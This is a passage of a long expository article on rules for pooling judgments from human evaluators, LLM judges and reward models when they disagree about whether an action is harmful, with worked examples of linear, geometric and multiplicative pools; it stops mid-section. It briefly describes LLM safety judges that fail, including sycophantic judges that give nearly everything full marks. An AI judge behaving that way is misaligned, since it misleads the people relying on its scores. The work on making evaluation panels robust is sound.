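# Combining evaluator judgments when evaluators disagree about whether an action is harmful or beneficial

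## What it means for evaluators to disagree about the sign

People often consult several evaluators before publishing a risky finding, approving a treatment or letting an AI system act. An evaluator can be a person, a language model (called a "judge" in this role) or a reward model, which has learned from preference data to score outputs. Someone must then combine their judgments into a single score, probability or decision. Statisticians, philosophers and engineers have proposed many rules for doing this. The choice of rule matters little when the evaluators agree, but it matters a great deal under sign disagreement, when some evaluators judge an action's net value to be negative and others judge it to be positive.

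Suppose five evaluators, Panel A, score the same action +3, +2, +2, +1 and −6, where positive numbers mean net benefit and negative numbers mean net harm. Their mean score is +0.4. Their median, the middle score, is +2, and it would still be +2 if the dissenter had also scored the action +2. Dropping the highest and lowest scores and averaging the rest gives +1.67. The minimum is −6. The same five scores can therefore clearly favor the action, barely favor it or strongly oppose it, depending on the rule used to combine them.

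Panel B's five members instead give probabilities that an action causes serious harm: 2%, 2%, 5%, 5% and 90%. The pooled probability ranges from 4% to 91% depending on the pooling rule, so it can exceed even the highest individual estimate.

Published evaluations already resolve such disagreements in different ways. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of language models as legal advisers, takes the median of three judges' scores, so scores of 1, 1 and 0 count as 1, whereas the mean would be 0.67. Switching to the mean would have moved two of its headline measures by about 0.04 on average. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) kept the more severe label when two clinicians disagreed about how badly a piece of medical advice could hurt a patient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) counted two-against-two ties among model judges in the medical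 AI's favour. The resulting safety rates looked optimistic compared with clinicians' ratings, and requiring unanimity seemed to work better, though on only 50 answers.

### Votes, scores, probabilities and rewards

Different forms of judgment carry different information. A yes-or-no vote has a direction but no size. A probability of harm measures how likely harm is, but not how bad it would be or what good the action might do. A signed score has both direction and size. Grabisch and Labreuche (2007), in *Bi-capacities Part I*, call the scale behind it bipolar, meaning that it runs from bad to good through a central neutral value. A score's sign depends on this neutral value, which serves as the zero point.

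Adding 7 to every score in Panel A gives 10, 9, 9, 8 and 1, with a mean of 7.4. These could pass for marks out of ten, and the 1 might mean "useless" or "dangerous". Rewards are usually ambiguous in the same way. A reward model trained only on comparisons between outputs learns differences between scores, and adding 100 to every score would leave the comparisons unchanged. A reward of −2 is therefore not enough to count as a harm signal, meaning a report that the action is net harmful or that harm is likely.

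The usual zero point is the value of not acting, but people can reasonably pick another. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) makes the choice explicit. Under its definition, an action harms someone if it leads to an outcome below a "default" utility and some alternative could have led to a better one. The paper describes a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence, injuring its passenger, to avoid hitting a stationary car. If the passenger's utility is 1 when unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the car, the swerve scores −0.5 measured from "unhurt" and +0.5 measured from what would have happened had the car done nothing. Two evaluators who agree on every fact could therefore report opposite signs. The size of a harm also depends on the default. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) measures it as the shortfall from the default or from the alternative's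 utility, whichever is lower.

Inaction can be harmful even when it is chosen as the zero point. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025), specialists rated possible actions in 100 real medical consultations on a nine-point scale of benefit against harm. Doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the advice of the AI models tested. Most of the severe errors were omissions. A panel can therefore injure a patient through a false alarm, which stops a harmless action, as well as through a missed harm, which lets a harmful one through.

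### Why evaluators split

Even similar evaluators often disagree about the sign. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, asked five language models to label answers about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe, and any two models gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of the answers. How much weight to give a lone report of harm depends on why the evaluators disagree, and there are at least four possible reasons.

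*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models each estimate as the true value plus an independent random error. If an action is truly worth +1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each evaluator has a 16% chance of scoring it below zero, and a panel of five has a 58% chance of containing at least one mistaken report of harm. In such a panel, a single mild report of harm is weak evidence, and averaging is a sensible response to it. This model fits Panel A badly. Four of its scores lie within a point of +2 and the fifth lies eight points below, a gap that errors with a standard deviation of 1 would almost never produce.

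Model judges produce this kind of noise, since rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can change the verdict. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares ways of combining verdicts across rewordings. One rule accepts a verdict only when more than half the rewordings agree. On one dataset, its results had a correlation of 0.63 with human scores, compared with 0.54 for averaging. On another, the correlation was only slightly higher than for averaging, at 0.55 compared with 0.54. The rule also gives no verdict on items where the rewordings split, which are the items at issue here.

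**Different information.** Four doctors approve an antibiotic, but a fifth, who has read an older chart, knows that the patient is allergic to it. The four approvals all rest on the same incomplete record, so it doesn't matter how many there are. Philosophers who defend giving disagreeing peers equal weight exclude such cases. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) explains that their debate assumes nobody holds private information. The debate's stock example is two friends who split the same restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45.

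Psychologists call the doctors' problem a "hidden profile", a task in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option, but pooling the facts that only single members know reveals the right one. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which groups given such tasks discussed common information substantially more than unique information, and found the right answer less often than groups whose members all had the full facts. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gives the September 11 attacks as a real example, because several agencies had clues to the plot but none put them together.

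When only one evaluator is informed, that evaluator's report of harm can outweigh all the others combined. But it does so because of the reason behind it, which a score of −6 doesn't convey. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses tasks in which each member's private clue, taken alone, still leaves the wrong option looking best. If a danger is apparent only when the clues are combined, no evaluator reports harm, and no rule for combining their scores will reveal it.

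Evaluators can disagree because they have different values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented messages in which a user describes psychiatric symptoms. The psychiatrists had trained together on the rubric but still agreed poorly. They disagreed more over suicide and self-harm than over attention-deficit disorder. One psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4 out of 5 for being clear about the limits of an AI, and another gave 163 of those a 2. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, while the other was content if the reply didn't pose as therapy and pointed to professional help.

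More raters would not settle that, and a mean of 3 would express neither standard. A lone harm report of this kind is correct by the reporter's own lights, so what remains open is whose standard should count. (The same paper shows why the direction of a scale needs fixing too. It describes the ratings once as running from worst to best and once, for the harm items, as rising with harm. The two readings give opposite answers on whether the strictest psychiatrist saw the most danger or the least.)

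Evaluators can disagree about the sign because one of them is broken or biased. The software that reads a judge's output often records a zero when it can't parse the reply. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) measured how often this happens across 13 open-weight judges and found rates of 0.6% on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, with the smallest judge failing on 33% of one set of multilingual items. If zero is the worst mark on the scale, the error looks like a report of harm, while on a signed scale it would read as "neutral" and could hide a real objection. Oesterling and colleagues found human annotators who marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something vile, although the task was to judge the model's reply. A harm report like that carries no information about the action and should be repaired or discarded.

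The majority could equally be at fault. Acharya and colleagues also describe sycophantic judges, which give nearly everything close to full marks. Four of those and one working judge would produce scores much like Panel A's, so we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

### Five tests for a rule

Elkin and Pettigrew hold that no single way of pooling opinions suits every occasion. Researchers in their field often list properties that a pooling rule might have and check which rules have them. When evaluators disagree about the sign, five questions about a rule matter most. The answers below assume that a panel goes ahead with an action whenever its pooled score is above zero.

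1. *Can one harm report change the decision?* If it can, the rule preserves the harm signal. Panel A's −6 pulls the mean down to +0.4, so the action proceeds, but a −9 would have stopped it at −0.2. The median stays at +2 however low the fifth score goes. The minimum stops the action at once.

2. *Does its severity count?* Change the −6 to −60 and the mean drops to −10.4, while the median doesn't move. A single-evaluator veto, which stops the action if anyone reports harm, responds to a −1 and a −60 in the same way.

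3. *Can added benefit cancel it?* This is compensation. With a −9 in the panel the mean is −0.2, and one enthusiast who moves from +3 to +5 brings it back to +0.2. Whether that is a fault depends on the subject. Oesterling and colleagues model annotators with rules in which features of a text can only count towards "unsafe", because they assume that nothing harmless in a text makes the rest of it safer. Wu and colleagues point out that medical decisions routinely balance benefit against harm, and there a rule with no compensation would forbid a good deal of ordinary treatment.

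4. *Does a unanimous "beneficial" stay beneficial?* It sounds too obvious to check, but some cautious rules fail. Suppose a rule takes the mean and subtracts one standard deviation as a penalty for disagreement. Scores of +1, +1, +1, +1 and +9 have a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 3.2, so the rule returns −0.6. All five evaluators favoured the action, and one of them liked it too much.

5. *How much damage can one faulty evaluator do?* Acharya and colleagues prove that a single bad judge can bias the mean without limit, however large the panel. Their proof lets the bad score grow with the panel, and a bounded scale caps the damage: between −10 and +10, one evaluator in five can shift the mean by at most 4 points. That is still enough to flip most close decisions. Two faulty evaluators out of five can't push the median outside the range of the other three scores. Under the minimum,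 one evaluator that reports harm by mistake stops everything the panel looks at.

The first and last questions are in tension, because a rule based only on scores treats an informed dissenter and a broken one alike. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) uses a rule that protects against the broken one. Five language models scored 2,849 AI-written medical answers from 0 to 1 for seven kinds of harm, and an answer counted as critical if the median score for any kind reached 0.4. Nemotron-30B's scores for privacy harm were 2.33 times the panel's average, but privacy decided only one critical verdict, because one model's high score cannot raise the median of five to 0.4 by itself.

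Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa argue that another juror, the habitually severe Gemma3-27B, keeps critical cases from being overlooked. Their figures can't show this, because an answer counts as critical only when at least three jurors score the same kind of harm at 0.4 or above, which excludes any danger that only Gemma flagged. Nobody checked the reports made by only one juror against a doctor's opinion, so we don't know how many were real harms the others missed and how many were false alarms.

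## Arithmetic averages and linear pools

The arithmetic mean is the rule most people think of first. If the evaluators' signed scores are s₁ to sₙ, their weighted mean is

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The linear pool applies the same formula to probabilities. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace it to a 1961 paper by the statistician M. Stone, or even to Laplace. With equal weights, Panel B's estimates of serious harm (2%, 2%, 5%, 5% and 90%) pool to 20.8%.

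Panel B's pooled probability of 20.8% isn't close to any member's own estimate. The 90% estimate contributes 18 percentage points, so the pool can't fall below 18% however low the other four estimates are. If the panel stops any action with more than a 10% pooled probability of serious harm, that one evaluator is enough to stop this one. This protection weakens as panels grow, because among twenty evaluators one estimate of 90% guarantees a pooled probability of only 4.5%.

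### What the mean does to a report of harm

The mean of signed scores takes severity into account. If Panel A's dissenter had given −10 instead of −6, the mean would have fallen from +0.4 to −0.4, which would have stopped the action. But with each added supporter, a dissenter needs to give a lower score to stop the action. On a scale from −10 to +10, six evaluators who each give only +2 outweigh a seventh who gives −10.

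In an arithmetic mean, benefits fully compensate for harms. With equal weights, one point of benefit from any evaluator cancels one point of harm from any other, so five scores of +0.4 have the same mean as Panel A. Unequal weights change how much benefit is needed to cancel a given harm, but they don't prevent the cancellation. If the dissenter's weight rises from 20% to 25% and the others share the rest equally, Panel A's mean drops to exactly zero, so a modest change in the weights can settle the decision.

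The mean also gives more weight to evaluators who use wider scales. Suppose two evaluators score from −1 to +1 and a third scores from −10 to +10, and nobody notices the difference. The first two give −1, their lowest possible score, and the third gives a mild +3. The mean is +0.33, so the action goes ahead. Dividing each score by the maximum of its scale gives −1, −1 and +0.3, with a mean of −0.57.

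Dividing scores leaves the zero point unchanged, but other ways of rescaling can move it. In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante cite a theorem that leads to adding up people's utilities after rescaling each person's to run from 0 to 1. An evaluator who thinks every available action is harmful would then give the least harmful one a 1. The panel can fix this by including "do nothing" among the options and measuring the others relative to it. The assumption that everyone's worst score represents the same amount of harm is harder to fix. For example, if one evaluator checks spelling and another checks drug doses, rescaling makes a typo count as much as an overdose.

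### The case for averaging

If the scores are comparable estimates of the same quantity, there is a good argument for the mean. Suppose you think exactly one member of Panel A is right about the action's value, and you have no idea which. Each score then has a one-in-five chance of being the true value, so the action's expected value is the mean score, +0.4. On this reading, the weights are degrees of trust, and anyone who maximizes expected value should want high scores to offset low ones.

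A second argument concerns accuracy. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss the diversity prediction theorem, according to which the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance. So whenever the estimates differ, the mean has a smaller squared error than the evaluators have on average. No other pooling rule guarantees this whatever the true value is.

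Suppose Panel A's dissenter is right and the true value is −6. The individual squared errors average 51.6 and the variance is 10.6, so the mean has a squared error of 41.0. The theorem holds, but the mean still has the wrong sign. A panel that has to say yes or no may care more about getting the sign right than about how close its estimate is to the true value.

### Two axioms that lead to linear pooling

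An argument from two axioms also supports linear pools for probabilities. The first axiom, eventwise independence, says that the pooled probability of an event should depend only on the evaluators' probabilities for that event. The second says that if every evaluator gives an event probability 1, its pooled probability should also be 1. Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that only linear pools satisfy both axioms when there are at least three possible outcomes.

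To see roughly why, suppose an action can end in no harm, mild harm or severe harm. The pooled probability of "some harm" must equal the sum of the pooled probabilities of mild and severe harm. By the first axiom, it can depend only on each evaluator's total for "some harm", not on how that total splits between mild and severe. Pooling the evaluators' totals must therefore give the same answer as pooling mild and severe harm separately and adding the results, and only weighted sums do this while staying between 0 and 1. If every evaluator gives an outcome probability 1, the pooled probability must also be 1, so the weights must add up to 1.

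Other rules, such as taking the median, can produce probabilities that don't sum to one. If three evaluators are each certain of a different outcome, the median probability of every outcome is zero. With only two outcomes and an odd number of evaluators, the medians always sum to one, and the median satisfies both axioms. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the linear pool when the only question is whether an action is harmful.

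Dietrich and List point out that eventwise independence prevents a kind of manipulation, because nobody can shift the pooled probability of a data leak by adding other hazards to the questionnaire or removing them. But it also requires each evaluator to carry the same weight on every event, which is awkward for a panel of specialists. Suppose a toxicologist gives poisoning 90% and a leak 10%, while a security engineer gives poisoning 10% and a leak 90%, and only one of the two can happen. If the panel gives each specialist full weight in their own field, the two pooled probabilities add up to 180%.

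The axiom is also implausible for composite events, because the pooled probability of "a leak or a fire" should depend on what the evaluators think about leaks and about fires. Leaving composites off the list of events doesn't always avoid linear pooling. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* (Dietrich and List, 2017) proves that the axioms still require it for many lists that aren't closed under "and" and "or". *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2014) proposes pooling the probabilities of the basic events first, then calculating those of the composites using an estimate of how the basic events are correlated.

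A linear pool can treat two events as correlated even when every evaluator considers them independent. Suppose two evaluators agree that an action's two safeguards fail independently, but one gives each safeguard a 10% chance of failing and the other gives each 50%. An equally weighted linear pool gives each safeguard a 30% chance of failing. It gives a 13% chance that both fail, which is the average of the evaluators' 1% and 25%, but if the failures were independent, the chance would be 9%.

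Elkin and Pettigrew see this as a flaw in linear pools, because a group that pools its probabilities and still assumes independence will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. In their coin-and-weather example, the group loses $52.50 on bets that pay $1,000. But the extra correlation makes sense if the weights are degrees of trust, since the failure of one safeguard is a reason to trust the pessimist more about the other. A panel that pools each failure rate and then multiplies gets a 9% chance that both fail, which leaves out part of the pessimist's warning.

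### Pooling before or after the evidence

The linear pool's main defect appears when new evidence arrives. Suppose a program makes an unexpected network connection. Evaluator 1 had thought such a connection 90% likely and thinks it means a leak 10% of the time. Evaluator 2 had thought it 10% likely and thinks it means a leak 90% of the time.

If both evaluators update on the connection first, they give a leak a 10% and a 90% chance, which average to 50%. If the panel pools their opinions first, it gives the connection a 50% chance and a connection together with a leak a 9% chance. Updating on the connection then puts the chance of a leak at 9/50, or 18%. A panel that shuts programs down at 25% would therefore shut this one down if the evaluators update before pooling, but leave it running if they pool before updating.

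A theorem that Madansky published in 1964 shows that, for two evaluators, a linear pool with fixed weights gives the same answer whether they update on evidence before or after pooling only if they agree on how likely the evidence was, they agree on how likely the action is to be harmful given that evidence, or one of them has all the weight. Geometric pools give the same answer in either order.

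Elkin and Pettigrew don't think the defect is fatal. They cite Raiffa (1968), who showed that the two orders give the same result if the panel changes its weights as it learns, multiplying each evaluator's weight by the probability they gave the evidence. In the example, Evaluator 1 predicted the connection, so the weights go from 50–50 to 90–10, and the weighted average is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%.

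The right answer depends on what the equal weights meant. If they meant that each evaluator's whole view was equally likely to be correct, the answer is 18%, because the connection was nine times as likely under Evaluator 1's view. If they meant that the two evaluators are equally good at interpreting a connection once it appears, the answer is 50%. Under the first reading, an evaluator who considers a warning sign rare but very serious loses most of their weight when it appears.

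Linear pools can also fail badly when evaluators have private information. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) imagines two people who each draw a ball from an urn with few white balls and put it back. Neither sees the other's draw. Suppose 10% of the balls are white, and a disaster follows if the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). Someone who draws white thinks the other person probably drew black, and so gives disaster a 10% chance. If both draw white, both estimate 10%, and any linear pool also gives 10%. But an observer who knows the setup can infer from the two estimates that both balls were white and disaster is certain. The two people can infer this too if they share their estimates, which removes the problem.

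A linear pool always falls within the range of the individual estimates, so it can't give a higher probability of harm than every evaluator did, even when their separate evidence together warrants one. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, a 2014 paper on combining forecasts, describes how the linear pool tends toward underconfidence as forecasters' views spread out. Elkin and Pettigrew identify a problem for anyone who would adopt either of two experts' probabilities after hearing that expert alone. No coherent prior lets such a person adopt the linear pool after hearing both, unless the two were certain to agree. Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling is defensible as a fair procedure for representing a group, but not as a way of using the group's evidence.

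### Averaging beliefs and values separately

A score for an action combines a belief about what will happen with a judgment of how good or bad it would be. Suppose a company wants to move its records to a new system that might leak them. Evaluator 1 thinks a leak is unlikely but would be disastrous. Evaluator 2 thinks a leak is likely and would be fairly good, because the public should see the records.

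| | Chance of leak | Value if leak | Value if no leak | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 0.1 | −10 | +2 | +0.8 |
| Evaluator 2 | 0.9 | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |
| Average of each input | 0.5 | −4.5 | +0.5 | −2.0 |

Each evaluator expects +0.8, so the mean score is +0.8. But averaging the probabilities and the values first, and then calculating the expected value, gives 0.5 × (−4.5) + 0.5 × 0.5 = −2.0. A panel that collects only overall scores would see two identical endorsements and miss that its members disagree about whether a leak would be bad.

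The gap of 2.8 points is a covariance, which measures how far the evaluators who think a leak more likely also mind it less. Here that relationship is strong, so averaging probabilities and values separately makes the action look worse. When the evaluators who think a leak more likely mind it more, separate averaging makes the action look better, so it is not a cautious rule in general. Suppose one evaluator gives a leak 90% and values it at −10, another gives it 10% and values it at 0, and both value "no leak" at +6. Their expected values are −8.4 and +5.4, with a mean of −1.5. Averaging the probabilities and values first gives +0.5, so the first evaluator's report of harm no longer stops the action.

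In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) consider a group whose beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and whose values depend only on its members' values. They require the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another (the Pareto principle). They prove that the only way to combine beliefs that meets all these conditions is to use one member's beliefs as the group's.

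Most of the replies give up all or part of the Pareto principle. Mongin calls agreement like that of the two evaluators "spurious unanimity", because they reach the same verdict for opposite reasons. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its rich neighbor. Some want it because they expect it to end the old way of life, and the others because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave the old way of life intact. Mongin argues that their unanimity gives an outside body no reason to build the bridge, since the citizens' reasons conflict and the Pareto principle doesn't determine whose should prevail.

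If he is right, a rule that turns a unanimous "beneficial" into a "harmful" isn't always wrong to do so. But his argument doesn't support the −2.0, because he says that spurious unanimity doesn't commit the observer to the shared preference or to its opposite.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, apply the Pareto principle only to choices between actions whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. They illustrate why with a duel in which each man values winning at +1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, and is at least 85% sure that he will win. Both men therefore want to fight, although they can't both be right about the odds. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler prove from the restricted principle that the group's beliefs must be a linear combination of its members' beliefs, and its values a linear combination of its members' values. With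 equal weights and equally confident men, the duel has a group value of −2. They conclude only that the men's agreement is no argument for the duel, not that the duel shouldn't happen.

Since this solution pools beliefs linearly, it has the same problem with evidence. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows this with a variant of the duel in which one man may have a better weapon and doesn't mind dying. When both men learn that he has no such weapon, the group value of the duel is −0.19 if they update before pooling and about +0.08 if the group updates its pooled beliefs, so the order changes the sign. Dietrich proves that a group must average its values linearly and pool its beliefs geometrically if it updates consistently and meets a continuity condition and a still weaker Pareto condition.

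Pivato and Tchouante object to both theorems. They argue that how to combine beliefs is a question about evidence, how to combine values is an ethical question, and there is no reason to expect one theorem to settle both. They also note that people may agree on a probability only because each lacks information that another has, as in Mongin's urn, so following even the restricted principle of Gilboa and colleagues can lead to a mistake.

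Their own condition applies only to gambles on which people with very different beliefs nearly agree, such as bets on a far-off decimal digit of an unknown quantity. It implies that the group's values must be a weighted sum of its members' values, but it doesn't constrain the group's beliefs. A panel that collects probabilities and values separately can therefore average the values and use another rule for the probabilities.

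## Geometric pooling of probabilities

The main alternative to averaging probabilities is geometric pooling, in which a panel takes the weighted geometric mean of its evaluators' probabilities for each outcome. With five equally weighted evaluators, the panel multiplies the five probabilities and takes the fifth root. The results rarely add up to 1 across outcomes, so the panel divides each by their total. Many papers call this logarithmic pooling. Engineers who combine readings from several sensors also call it "Chernoff fusion", according to *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* by Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues.

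Suppose the only outcomes are harm and no harm, and the evaluators give harm the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, with weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1. Before rescaling, the two geometric means are

harm: p₁^w₁ × … × pₙ^wₙ

no harm: (1 − p₁)^w₁ × … × (1 − pₙ)^wₙ

Dividing both by the same total leaves their ratio unchanged, and that ratio is the pooled odds of harm:

pooled odds = [p₁/(1 − p₁)]^w₁ × … × [pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^wₙ

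For a yes-or-no event, the odds given by the geometric pool are the geometric mean of the evaluators' odds. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the pooled log-odds are the average of the evaluators' log-odds.

Panel B's estimates of serious harm were 2%, 2%, 5%, 5% and 90%. As odds, these are 0.0204, 0.0204, 0.0526, 0.0526 and 9. Their product is 0.0000104, and the fifth root of that is 0.101. Odds of 0.101 correspond to a probability of 0.101/1.101, or 9.2%.

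The linear pool gave 20.8%, so a panel that stops actions with a pooled probability above 10% would stop this one under linear pooling but allow it under geometric pooling. The dissenter's estimate still raises the geometric pool, since the other four estimates pool to only 3.2%. But the dissenter would have to give an estimate of 94% for the panel to stop the action under geometric pooling.

The geometric pool is much more sensitive than the linear pool to differences near 0% and 100%. If one of the evaluators who said 2% says 0.01% instead, the linear pool falls from 20.8% to 20.4%, while the geometric pool falls from 9.2% to 3.4%. If only the dissenter's estimate changes, from 90% to 99.9%, the linear pool rises from 20.8% to 22.8% and the geometric pool from 9.2% to 20.5%. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) notes the same sensitivity to probabilities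 near zero when pooling language models' predictions.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains why it is natural to average log-odds. If the evaluators start from the same probability, the change in each one's log-odds measures the strength of the evidence they received. The geometric pool is then the probability someone would reach after receiving evidence of average strength. In a panel of five, each evaluator's evidence therefore counts at a fifth of its strength.

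### The same answer before and after the evidence

The best-known argument for geometric pooling concerns new evidence. In the earlier example of a program that makes an unexpected network connection, the linear pool put the chance of a leak at 50% if the evaluators updated first and 18% if the panel pooled first. The geometric pool starts from these probabilities:

| | Connection and leak | Connection, no leak | No connection |
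|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 9% | 81% | 10% |
| Evaluator 2 | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Geometric mean | 9% | 9% | 30% |
| Geometric pool | 18.75% | 18.75% | 62.5% |

Once the connection appears, only the first two columns remain possible. They are equally likely in the pool, so the chance of a leak is 50%. If the evaluators update before pooling, one gives a leak a 10% chance and the other gives it 90%, or odds of 1/9 and 9. The geometric mean of those odds is 1, which is again a 50% chance.

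Madansky (1964) called a pooling rule "externally Bayesian" if the order of pooling and updating makes no difference. His definition also covers evidence that isn't one of the outcomes the panel is assessing. Suppose two evaluators put the probability of harm at 10% and 50%, and then a test comes back positive. They agree that a positive result is nine times as likely if the action is harmful, so each multiplies their odds of harm by 9.

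If the evaluators update first, their odds become 1 and 9, which pool to 3, or 75%. If they pool first, the pooled odds are 1/3, and multiplying by 9 gives 3 again. The results match because the weights add up to 1. The square root of 9 times the square root of 9 is 9, so the test counts once. The linear pool gives 70% if the evaluators update first and 79% if they pool first.

Dietrich and List point out that without external Bayesianity, someone who controls a piece of evidence can influence the group by choosing when to disclose it. Geometric pools with fixed weights are not the only rules with this property. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) identified all such rules in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, including some geometric pools whose weights vary with the opinions being pooled. Dietrich and List consider the extra conditions that would exclude these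 variable-weight pools technical and not very compelling.

A geometric pool can also depend on how finely the panel divides the outcomes. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two forecasters who both give "no rain" a 50% chance but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Pooling over heavy rain, light rain and no rain gives "no rain" a 52% chance, while pooling over just rain and no rain leaves it at 50%.

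The gap can be much larger among specialists. Suppose a toxicologist gives poisoning 49%, a data leak 1% and no harm 50%, and a security engineer gives poisoning 1%, a leak 49% and no harm 50%. The geometric means are 7%, 7% and 50%, so after rescaling, the chance of harm is 14/64, or 22%, even though both evaluators put it at 50%. If evaluators disagree about the kind of harm, the panel should pool a single probability of "any harm" so that pooling doesn't greatly lower the chance of harm.

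### Shared and private information

External Bayesianity is a sensible requirement when all the evaluators receive the same evidence, but Dietrich and List argue that it isn't when each has private evidence. They argue that even a unanimous probability shouldn't always become the group's probability then. If several experts each rise from a low probability to 90% on separate evidence, a geometric pool, like a linear one, stays at 90%, which understates their combined evidence.

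For private evidence they recommend multiplicative pooling, which multiplies the evaluators' probabilities without taking a root and then corrects for what they already had in common. If all n evaluators started from the same prior probability of harm, the formula is

pooled odds = (product of the evaluators' odds) ÷ (prior odds)^(n − 1)

Each evaluator's odds include the prior odds once, so their product includes them n times, and dividing by the prior odds n − 1 times removes the extra copies. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) warns that leaving out this correction double-counts the prior. Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative pools give the same result whether one evaluator updates on private evidence before pooling or the group updates on it afterwards.

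Multiplicative pooling suits the case of the five doctors, one of whom has read an older chart and knows about the patient's allergy. Suppose all five started with a 5% estimate of a dangerous reaction, four learned nothing more, and reading the chart raised the fifth doctor's estimate to 90%. Linear pooling gives 22%, geometric pooling gives 13%, and multiplicative pooling gives 90%. The 90% is right because the other four doctors learned nothing that casts doubt on the chart.

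The multiplicative pool needs a number that the other rules don't, and it is extremely sensitive to it. For Panel B, the choice of prior takes the result well outside the range that the other rules produce:

| Shared prior probability of harm | Multiplicative pool for Panel B |
|---|---|
| 2% | 98.4% |
| 5% | 57.5% |
| 10% | 6.4% |
| 50% | 0.001% |

If the prior is 2%, the two evaluators who say 2% have learned nothing, the two who say 5% have found slight evidence of harm, and the dissenter has found strong evidence of harm. If the prior is 50%, the four low estimates are separate pieces of strong evidence that the action is safe. A panel that can't state its members' priors shouldn't use this rule.

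The formula also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the action is harmful. If the four low estimates all rest on the same incomplete record, multiplying them counts that record four times.

The same arithmetic works for votes if each judge's accuracy is known. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) derives the rule for language-model judges that are equally accurate on harmful and harmless items. A vote from a judge with accuracy a multiplies the odds of the verdict it supports by a/(1 − a). Suppose four judges with 70% accuracy vote "safe", one with 99% accuracy votes "harmful", and the prior is 50%. The odds of harm are 99 ÷ (7/3)⁴, or 3.3, so harm is 77% likely despite the four-to-one vote. This again assumes that the judges' errors are independent.

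Geometric pooling reflects private evidence but understates its strength. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, consider two people who start with the same opinions about a coin's bias. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. The geometric pool of their new opinions is what one person would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. Together they saw 100 heads in 200 tosses, so the pool reflects the right proportion of heads but only half as much data.

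They also explain why someone might accept that loss. If the two people pool multiplicatively after every toss, they count the early tosses again each time. In their example, one person tosses heads then tails, and the other tosses tails twice. After two rounds of pooling, they have the opinions of someone who saw two heads in six tosses, although together they saw one head in four. Geometric pooling keeps the proportions of heads and tails right however often they pool.

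Consulting people one at a time creates the opposite problem, because the result of geometric pooling then depends on the order. Someone who starts at 50% and pools geometrically with a 90% evaluator, then with a 10% evaluator, using equal weights each time, ends up at 37%. In the other order, the result is 63%. Multiplying the odds gives 50% in either order. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, show that when the new opinion also changes opinions on other matters, multiplying the odds is the only standard rule for which the order never matters.

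*A theory of Bayesian groups* (Dietrich, 2019) sorts these cases by who learns the evidence and whether the group already had a probability for it. The network connection was one of the outcomes the panel was assessing, so the group had a probability for it. The test result was not one of those outcomes, and the evaluators knew only how likely it was if the action was harmful and if it was harmless. The table gives the rules that always let the group update correctly, under mild further conditions. "Geometric" pooling here can use weights with any total.

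| Who learns the evidence | The group had a probability for it | The group had no probability for it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Geometric, with at least one weight above zero | Geometric, with weights that add up to 1 |
| Exactly one member | Geometric, with every weight above zero | Multiplicative, with every weight equal to 1 |
| Any number of members | Geometric, with every weight above zero | No rule works |

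Linear pooling appears nowhere in the table. The last cell describes many real panels, whose members read the same briefing and then make their own inquiries. Dietrich argues that such groups consider too few possibilities, and the impossibility disappears if they also assign probabilities to the evidence they might receive. A panel can also avoid the impossibility by collecting its members' probabilities before the briefing, pooling them multiplicatively and then updating the result once on the briefing's contents.

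### Which reports can act as a veto

Multiplication gives most influence to the smallest numbers. Whether that protects a report of harm depends on whether the panel multiplies probabilities of harm or probabilities of safety. Panel B's five reports give four different figures:

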